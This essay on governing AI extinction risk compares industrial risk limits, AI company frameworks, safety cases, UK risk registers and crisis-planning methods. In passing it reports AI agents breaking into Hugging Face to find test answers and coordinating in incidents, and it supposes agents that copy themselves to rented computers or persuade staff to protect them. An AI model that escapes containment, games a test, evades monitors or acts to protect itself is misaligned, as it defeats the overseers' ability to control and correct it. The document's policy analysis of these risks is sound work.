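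In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet, and they concentrate on the last group. Anyone who calculates expected losses from past events alone gives human extinction a frequency of zero. Carpenter and colleagues call this habit the Lucretius problem, after the Roman poet who observed that people take the largest river they have seen for the largest there is.

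Carpenter and colleagues want one team to write detailed scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters to estimate the probability and cost of each, again and again. Their example of such a scenario is one that the US government sent to insurers, in which a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday in a light south-westerly wind. Separating the teams makes sense because details make a story more convincing but less probable. Carpenter and colleagues expect the process to restrain both excessive pessimism and complacency.

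Writing scenarios of AI catastrophe can't reveal how many remain unimagined. Astronomers estimate how many large asteroids they have missed partly from how often they rediscover known ones. Independent teams of scenario writers could likewise count how often they invent the same scenario. If the teams kept repeating each other, they would probably have found most of what people can imagine, though a superintelligence might still think of something else.

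Extinction needs a longer chain of failures than other catastrophes do. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, list six barriers that would have to fail: the technical work of alignment, safety evaluations, containment, governance, emergency intervention, and finally people's ability to survive and recover. Someone who gave each barrier a 30% chance of failing and multiplied would get a risk of about 1 in 1,400. But Sienicki and Sienicki warn against assuming that the barriers are independent, and they give no probabilities at all. They split the risk of an existential outcome like this:

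P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × P(no recovery given catastrophe) + P(existential outcome without a catastrophe)

The last term covers a slow loss of human control without any single disaster. The formula is true by definition, so it provides no evidence that the risk is high or low, but it shows what anyone who claims to know the total has to estimate. Sienicki and Sienicki also stress that evidence for one step is not evidence for the whole path. For example, the break-outs of 2026 showed that containment can fail, but not whether people could survive and recover.

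Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, finds most discussion of extinction from AI rather vague. Chin maps the steps that could lead to six kinds of catastrophe, including sudden and gradual loss of control, but again gives no probabilities. So the models with the best numbers cover only harms far less severe than extinction. The analyses that do cover extinction either have no numbers or, like Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of 5%, depend on personal judgement at every step.

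### How other industries set limits

Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplaces, sorts risks into three zones. It worked out the scheme for nuclear power stations in 1988 and later applied it to industry in general:

| Zone | Yearly chance of death for a member of the public | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop, except in extraordinary circumstances |
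| Tolerable | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1 million | Reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1 million | Keep up the usual precautions |

The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from a 1949 court case about a coal miner killed by a collapsing tunnel. An operator has to take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose sprinklers at a chemical works would cost £5 million and prevent one death on average, a benefit the government values at about £2 million. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject them, but under the British rule an operator near the top of the tolerable zone would probably have to install them, because a cost of two and a half times the benefit is not grossly disproportionate.

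Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's yearly risk of death from AI is at least as high as the yearly risk of extinction. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% in ten years is over 100 times the British limit. A 5% risk over a century is five times the limit. The superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100 falls in the tolerable zone, where operators must keep looking for reasonable precautions. Only the much lower risk they forecast for the years before 2030 is broadly acceptable.

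The Executive is stricter about accidents that kill many people at once. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. At the superforecasters' average rate to 2100, extinction would happen once in 20,000 years, which is within that limit. But the limit was meant for a single industrial site where an accident might kill 50 people, and AI might kill eight billion.

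Touzet and colleagues examined nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine probabilities with firm guarantees against the worst events. Reactor designers, for instance, have to show that a reactor would withstand certain accidents, however unlikely. Nobody understands today's AI models well enough to give such a guarantee about their behaviour, so Touzet and colleagues want more research on provably safe AI systems.

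### What AI companies and laws limit

AI companies mostly set levels of capability at which they must add safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two. The company does not release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk. If a model reaches "Critical" capability, the company must also have safeguards in place during development.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model to reach its Critical threshold. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded with stronger safeguards for Astra's release, so the threshold changed the conditions for proceeding but did not limit capability.

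It also did not cap the risk. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and one keeps its model in a sealed computer system while the other lets anyone download it. Both models have crossed the same threshold, but the risks are very different. Touzet and colleagues point out that a capability score should be an input to a risk model, not its output.

The phrase "sufficiently minimized" has no numerical definition, and other companies are no more precise. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies with such policies, which are meant to keep risk at an "acceptable level". Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* reported that OpenAI may also adjust its standards if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections. In August 2026 OpenAI began to rewrite the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety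 Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

The European Union's Code of Practice sets out how companies can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to assess four "systemic" risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They must use "state of the art" methods to model how each risk could come about and estimate its size. Jackson and colleagues note that the Code doesn't define these methods and that experts don't agree on them. Chin adds that the Code treats risk modelling as tracing pathways to harm, which a company can do without calculating a probability. The Code leaves companies to propose what level of risk is acceptable.

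California's law SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. It counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. Britain's Health and Safety Executive uses almost the same number of deaths but also sets a maximum frequency for accidents that deadly, which SB 53 does not. SB 53 also puts an accident that kills 51 people in the same category as one that kills everyone. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company complies with SB 53 and the European rules.

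| Rule | What it limits or requires | Does it cap the chance of extinction? |
|---|---|---|
| British tolerability limits | A person's yearly chance of death | Yes, if someone could estimate it |
| OpenAI's capability thresholds | Release or development without extra safeguards | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies must model and estimate four risks | No, though loss of control is one of the four |
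| SB 53 | Large developers must publish their methods | No |

A limit on AI capability that every developer obeyed could indirectly limit the risk. If systems below the limit were almost certainly too weak to kill everyone, the remaining risk would come mainly from the chance that this judgement was wrong. Researchers can at least partly test what weaker systems can't do.

OpenAI moved towards such a ceiling on November 30, 2026, when it proposed that all leading developers limit how far their systems exceed human abilities and raise the limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the company did not specify the first limit or the evidence a developer would need to raise it.

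### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The owner of a system states an overall claim, divides it into smaller claims and supplies evidence for each. A company that wanted to train a powerful AI model might claim that the training would harm nobody outside the company. It could support this by arguing that the model can't reach the internet, that monitors would notice if it did, and that staff could stop it in time. Its evidence might include tests in which other AI models tried to break out.

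OpenAI is still working towards safety cases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls them an "aspirational north star" and says it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Under OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves from research to use by staff, and another before general release. According to 日本時事新聞, the company can stop training or withhold the model if the evidence isn't good enough.

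If a safeguard passes n independent tests without failing, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 clean tests, a company could claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. It would need three million to claim a rate below 1 in a million. Even those would provide little evidence if the model detected that it was being tested, or if it was much less capable than the models the safeguard would later have to contain. A safety case could in principle include a limit on the chance of extinction, but tests like these could not support a strict one.

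The owner of a system also has an interest in concluding that it is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The Royal Air Force had a safety case for the Nimrod, but a public inquiry found that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe and had missed the faults that caused the fire. In November 2026, OpenAI began letting four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). That should make it harder for the company to leave out awkward evidence.

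Jackson and colleagues don't expect safety cases to replace risk models, because an argument that one system is safe isn't designed to cover every possible danger or estimate how likely each is. They would use a risk model as part of the evidence for a safety case. No such model exists yet for extinction, which they acknowledge in effect by leaving out most loss-of-control risk.

### Whether a rough number helps

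Both sides of this argument have used the Reactor Safety Study as an example. A review panel reported in 1978 that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates, and in January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its support for the study's summary. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down after a valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening. Regulators had worried most about breaks in large pipes, but the study had correctly found that small leaks and human error mattered more. Its ranking of the dangers was valuable even though its estimate of the total risk was unreliable.

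People who want to model AI risk expect a similar benefit. To build a model, they have to state assumptions that others can challenge, and the model shows which step an attacker or an escaped agent would find hardest. Two models' estimates of the total damage can differ tenfold even when the same precaution reduces it most in both. Jackson and colleagues therefore recommend using several models built on different assumptions, as climate scientists do. Officials can then be more confident in the results the models share, and researchers can look for the assumptions that cause any differences.

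Critics fear that officials will overlook the uncertainty in the total. Some of the workshop's participants worried that a more detailed model can look more accurate while depending on more guesses. A lower bound is especially dangerous as a test of safety. If a company models ten routes to disaster and finds a total risk of 1 in 100,000, it may appear to meet a limit of 1 in 10,000 even though an eleventh route carries a risk of 1 in 100. The company would also choose most of the assumptions and could keep adjusting them until the estimated risk was acceptable.

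Both sides are right, but about different uses of risk models. A rough model is good enough for deciding whether to spend the next $10 million on better monitoring or better containment, where a mistake wastes some money, but not for certifying that a system is safe for humanity. Jackson and colleagues similarly think that lower bounds and rankings may be adequate for choosing precautions, while safety limits call for cautious assumptions and upper bounds. They also want modellers to revise their work whenever a much stronger AI model or a new kind of attack appears, as well as on fixed dates.

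### Who may accept the risk

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees them. Outside assessors can publish their findings but don't decide whether the company goes ahead. A few people can therefore accept a risk on behalf of everyone else.

British safety rules set the risk limit for workers at 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the limit for the public, because workers have agreed to do the job, are paid for it and can leave. By that reasoning, an AI company's employees could reasonably run a greater risk than their neighbours. But extinction would also kill the neighbours, along with people in countries that have no say over the company and may gain little from its products.

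The arguments for leaving the decision to companies don't give them a right to make it. The best one is that companies understand their models better than any official does and can act within minutes. Another is that if every country had a veto, any one of them could block a system that might save millions of lives elsewhere. A third is that governments already accept risks for people who never agreed to them when they license a dam or a nuclear reactor. But the government that licenses a dam answers to the people living below it and doesn't earn the profits from the electricity.

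Touzet and colleagues leave the acceptable level of risk to be decided democratically. In one arrangement they describe, developers would model the risks, independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with a limit set in advance. The workshop's participants wanted to keep auditors separate from anyone who sells services to the developers. Some of them favoured an international body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which combines the work of many independent modellers. They acknowledged that governments have pressed that panel to play down its findings, and expected AI companies and their governments to put similar pressure on an AI body.

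Such a regulator would soon face a developer who could not show whether the risk of extinction was above or below the limit. Treating this as a failure would in effect ban the most advanced AI until the evidence improved, but if the regulator let the developer proceed, the limit would have no effect on the risk. The regulator could instead approve small increases in capability, each only after outside assessors had tested the safeguards on the previous system. It would learn more that way than from a single large decision, but it would still accept an unmeasurable chance of extinction with each approval.

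## Whether extinction fits in a risk register

Britain's National Risk Register covers 95 risks, from heavy snow to a nuclear accident, and the government uses it to decide what to plan and train for. It doesn't include human extinction or loss of control of AI, although British ministers now discuss the latter in public. Officials designed the register for emergencies that the country would survive, and its rules make it hard to include any other kind.

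### How Britain compiles the register

The register is the public version of a classified assessment. For each risk, the responsible department writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario". According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), this is the worst plausible version of the risk after officials have excluded highly unlikely extremes. The pandemic scenario is a new disease that causes symptoms in up to half the population.

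The department then estimates the chance that the scenario will happen at least once in the next five years. For malicious risks such as terrorism, which can change faster, the period is two years, and officials weigh the attackers' intent and ability and the vulnerability of their targets. The department also scores the scenario's impact in seven areas, including human welfare, essential services and the economy, and combines these into a single score. Outside experts challenge the results. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2023) sets out the bands:

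| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The limits of the likelihood and death bands rise about fivefold at each step. The top likelihood band starts at only 25% because officials regard every risk in the register as fairly unlikely. A pandemic scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact.

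These rules exclude extinction before anyone scores it. Officials have to discard highly unlikely extremes, so they will discard the version of an AI accident in which everyone dies unless they already accept one of the higher estimates of its likelihood. They also score mainly the harm within Britain. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that the classified assessment leaves out risks judged less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year. The superforecasters' average rate for extinction up to 2100, about 1 in 20,000 a year, is above that threshold, but their rate for the 2020s is far below it, at about 1 in 8 million a year.

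The rules are reasonable for their purpose. A hospital can work out how many masks and beds it needs from a scenario in which half the country falls ill, but not from one in which everybody dies.

*Preparing for Extreme Risks*, a 2021 report by a House of Lords committee, examined the system and recommended a new office for preparedness and resilience under a government chief risk officer. The government drew on the committee's inquiry when it revised its methods, and now looks five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards. That is still a short period for a danger whose probability some forecasters estimate over a century.

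### Where the government has put AI

Since 2023 the register has covered only acute risks, which are separate events that need an emergency response, such as floods and terrorist attacks. The government treats AI as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that gradually damages the economy, security or people's way of life. Climate change and antibiotic resistance are in the same category.

In July 2025 the UK government published a separate document on chronic risks, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which covers 26 of them, including the use and capabilities of AI. Its method suits deep uncertainty better than the register's. Officials decided that ordinary assessments based on probability work less well for lasting problems that affect many systems at once, so they used workshops and scenarios instead. They also advise organisations on running their own workshops, and warn against dwelling on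 "overly utopian or dystopian perspectives". That is good advice for a company planning for a skills shortage, but it would steer a discussion of AI away from extinction.

In February 2026 the independent MP Iqbal Mohamed asked whether the next register would include loss of control. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, made no promise. He replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026) that AI was already a chronic risk and that the science department kept its own register of AI risks, which included loss-of-control scenarios. The previous October he had given a similar answer about climate tipping points, explaining in *Climate Change* (Jarvis, 2025) that the national register focuses on acute risks likely to occur within two to five years.

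A second question was about how the government coordinated its preparations for loss of control. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister in the science department, replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026) by describing research at the AI Security Institute and a fund of up to £27 million for work on alignment. The research may well matter more than any committee, but it doesn't establish who would take charge in an emergency.

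The July 2026 edition added seven risks, including a cyberattack on the water supply, a failure of widely used digital systems and interference in elections. None of them is loss of control over AI. AI is still classed as a chronic risk, and departments have to show how it could worsen the emergencies they are responsible for, for example by making cyberattacks faster and easier to launch.

This arrangement works when a criminal uses AI to carry out a familiar kind of attack, but much less well when an AI agent attacks without anyone telling it to. If the register has no entry for that emergency, no department can explain how AI worsens it. The usual method for malicious risks would also require officials to assess the attacker's intent, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were only looking for the answers to a test.

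By September 2026 the government was preparing for an acute risk in practice. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament, described the summer's incidents, including one in which hundreds of agents coordinated over several days. Narayan said that known security measures and full monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incidents. He also announced £115 million for two programmes, one on biological dangers from AI and one to build the government's ability to respond to incidents involving AI agents.

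In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warned that a major AI incident could spread faster and wider than the emergencies governments are used to, and named loss of control as a risk to hospitals and utilities. A danger that could spread in hours and needs its own response team meets the government's definition of an acute risk. Slow erosion of human control, like the accumulating harms Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes, is closer to a chronic risk, so AI belongs in both documents.

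### What a matrix does to extinction

Suppose an official accepts a 0.1% chance that AI kills everyone within five years. On the British scales, extinction scores 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact. Many organisations multiply the two scores, which gives 5. An accident with a 20% chance of killing 150 people scores 4 for likelihood and 3 for impact. Its product is 12, so it looks more than twice as serious as extinction. But the expected deaths are 8.2 million for extinction and 30 for the accident.

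The British government plots the scores on a grid rather than multiplying them. Since each step represents a roughly fivefold increase, adding the scores would be a better guide to expected deaths than multiplying them. Even then, extinction scores 6 and the accident scores 7. The ranking is wrong because the impact scale stops at 1,000 deaths. If the bands continued upwards in steps of five, the death of everyone in Britain would score 11 and the death of everyone in the world 14. Extinction would then total 15, which is eight steps above the accident, or a factor of about 390,000. That is close to the true ratio of 270,000.

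With the cap in place, extinction would go in the same box as a civil nuclear accident. The bottom likelihood band similarly groups a 1 in 600 chance with a 1 in 6 million chance. Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher's proposal to put bias and extinction on one matrix would need much longer scales to avoid these problems.

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox found in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks. A matrix can also rate a smaller risk above a larger one, especially when the more severe risks are less likely, as is usual with disasters.

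In a simple case based on one of Cox's examples, a matrix counts likelihoods above 50% and losses above £500,000 as high. A 60% chance of losing £150,000 is high on one scale and low on the other, so the matrix rates it "medium". A 40% chance of losing £350,000 is low on both, so it is rated "low". But the expected losses are £90,000 and £140,000 respectively, so dealing with the medium risk first would be a mistake. Cox concluded that for risks like these, a matrix can be worse than choosing at random.

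Better scales wouldn't tell an official which likelihood to enter. The published estimates fall in four of the five bands:

| Estimate | Chance over five years | Likelihood score |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger: at least 10% over ten years | 5.1% | 4 |
| AI safety leaders: 25% before 2100, including disempowerment | 1.9% | 3 |
| 5% over a century | 0.26% | 2 |
| Superforecasters: 0.38% by 2100 | 0.02% | 1 |

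These figures assume that the risk is the same every year, which few of the forecasters believe. They also depend on the period assessed. If officials classed a rogue AI as a malicious risk, they would look only two years ahead, and Hubinger's estimate would fall to 2.1% and its score from 4 to 3.

Officials could reply that they use the matrix to compare emergencies and plan for them, and that nobody has to use it to divide a budget. They also record how confident they are in each score and show the uncertainty. In the 2026 register, the likelihood of a digital outage runs from 1% to more than 25%, and its impact from moderate to catastrophic, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. They could show similar ranges for loss of control. If those covered almost the whole grid, readers could at least see that they shouldn't rank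 the risk by its position.

Assessing risks over a longer period would also help. A 2022 US law requires the Department of Homeland Security to seek expert estimates of catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. RAND's 2024 assessment under that law covered AI along with dangers such as nuclear war and supervolcanoes. Toby Ord's estimate comes to about 3% over 30 years, compared with 0.5% over five.

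### What an entry would still achieve

An entry also gives people work to do, most of which doesn't depend on the score. Each risk in the British system belongs to a lead department, which must ensure that plans exist for response and recovery. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), in the year to June 2026 the government also tested its preparedness in 23 areas of emergency response and, for the first time, gave a dedicated team the job of challenging the findings. It ran Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in British history, and a trial of independent panels that will examine its plans for the most serious emergencies. Officials also update the classified assessment on a rolling basis.

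By contrast, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* gives the views of more than 1,300 experts on risks up to 2036. It covers a longer period than the British register, but no department has to act on the results.

A place near the top of the register doesn't guarantee good preparation. Mengesha and colleagues point out that pandemic influenza topped the British register from 2008 to 2020. The government had prepared for one kind of disease and failed to anticipate that people without symptoms would spread Covid-19. Its pandemic scenario now covers all five routes by which diseases spread. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, a review of the assessment method, recommended using scenarios to explore uncertainty. A current review is considering several scenarios for each risk, and the government plans to apply its lessons from 2027.

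Planners could repeat the influenza mistake with AI. A department that prepared only for another break-in like the one at Hugging Face might be helpless against agents that copied themselves to thousands of computers, or that persuaded staff to protect them.

Naming an owner for the risk would be useful, but it isn't clear who that should be. Narayan answered for the science department in March and for the Cabinet Office in September. He said in October, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), that the prime minister had given him a seat at the cabinet table. The National Cyber Security Centre, the AI Security Institute and a prime minister's taskforce are also working on the problem. In an emergency that lasted hours, officials could lose much of that time deciding who was in charge.

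### Planning from the response backwards

Mengesha and colleagues propose preparing for AI crises by asking what a government would need to be able to do in many different ones, and which of those abilities it should build first. Their approach doesn't start from how likely each crisis is.

One approach begins with four kinds of crisis: loss of control, a seizure of power with AI's help, biological attacks and cyberattacks. It divides each kind into scenarios using three questions with two possible answers each. For loss of control, the questions are whether the AI is in a few hands or many, whether the harm is tangible, and whether the AI has been improving itself. The eight combinations of answers give eight types of scenario, including some that a planner guided by likelihood might have dropped. If the scenario is that an unreleased model copies itself to rented computers, officials can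 ask who would notice, which agency would take charge and what legal power it would have to switch the computers off. They can answer these questions without knowing whether the chance of such an escape is 1% or 20%.

The next step is to list the abilities a government might need, such as containing a model or acting jointly with other countries. For each scenario, assessors decide whether an ability would be relevant, whether officials could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They also give it a score from 1 to 3 for how much it would help and another for the harm it might do to other people.

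A government can then choose according to its attitude to risk. A cautious one might build whatever helps in most scenarios and rarely does harm. Another might treat the work as insurance and pay only for what the worst cases require.

In a trial, the team rated 13 of the 65 abilities once or twice each. A government would have to prepare all but one of the 13 in advance. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13, with no substitute for any of them. This makes partial preparation much less useful than it looks. If 12 essential abilities each have an independent 90% chance of being ready, the chance that all 12 are ready is only 28%.

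Coordination within government and between countries ranked first under most of the selection rules. When the team counted only abilities that could stop a crisis by themselves, containing AI systems already in use ranked first, and coordination within government fell almost to zero. The worst cases added only one group to the list, the abilities to contain models, computing equipment, other infrastructure and systems in use.

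Mengesha and colleagues don't put much weight on these rankings, because the trial was so small and they did the rating themselves. The method also depends on which scenarios people include. When American officials drew up 15 national planning scenarios in the 2000s, 12 of them involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of abilities. Weighting every scenario equally doesn't avoid this, because adding five more cyberattack scenarios gives cyberattacks more influence over the result. And the method assumes that a response is still possible. It can show what would help while people can still switch the computers off, but nothing on the list would help once they had lost that power for good.

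Even so, this is a better basis for preparation than a score of 1 and 5. Two of the steps the team recommends cost little: choosing a lead institution for each kind of crisis, and checking in advance that officials know whom to call at AI companies and in allied governments. In the 2007–08 financial crisis and the Covid-19 pandemic, governments built networks of contacts like these only after the emergency had begun.

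### A draft entry for loss of control

The British format could hold an entry like this one, which describes a survivable scenario and keeps extinction on separate lines:

| Field | Draft entry | Can the owner fill it in honestly? |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | During a test, an AI agent copies itself to rented computers in several countries and disrupts power and hospitals for weeks | Yes |
| Beyond the scenario | People never regain control, and everyone dies | Yes, though the register's rules exclude it |
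| Type | Acute, made worse by chronic trends | Yes |
| Owner | One named minister | Yes, once the prime minister chooses |
| Chance of the scenario in five years | A range from expert judgement | Only with low confidence |
| Chance of extinction in five years | Blank | **No** |
| Impact of the scenario | 3 to 5, like a digital outage | Roughly |
| Impact of extinction | 8.2 billion deaths | Yes, but the top band hides it |
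| Prevention | Security rules for AI companies; an agreement between countries | In part |
| Chance that the safeguards fail | Blank | **No** |
| Response | Who detects the escape, who can order a shutdown, whom to call abroad | In part |
| Recovery | Restore systems from backups; after extinction, none | Yes |
| Risk that remains | Blank | **No** |
| Next review | In three months, or after a serious incident or a much stronger model | Yes |

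Officials should leave the three blanks empty. If they entered a 1 for the likelihood of extinction because they had nothing better, the risk would fall to the bottom of any list sorted by score, and readers would mistake the number for a finding. Officials could instead print the range from 0.02% to 5% beside the blank and say whose estimate each figure is. The risk's owner could still justify particular measures by asking how likely extinction would have to be for each one to be worth its cost.

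The gaps in the response field are easier to close. Ministers can decide who has the authority to order a shutdown, and officials could quickly test whether the order would reach the right people by running an exercise. If the scenario involved an AI agent running on computers in four countries, officials might find that they had the legal power to switch off only those in Britain.

The prevention field is the hardest to fill with anything that would work. The lead department for floods can build a wall, but a British minister can't stop a training run in California. Narayan told Parliament that no country could deal with these risks alone. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Until they do, the owner of this entry would be responsible for a risk that arises mostly abroad,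 and could do much more about the response than the cause.
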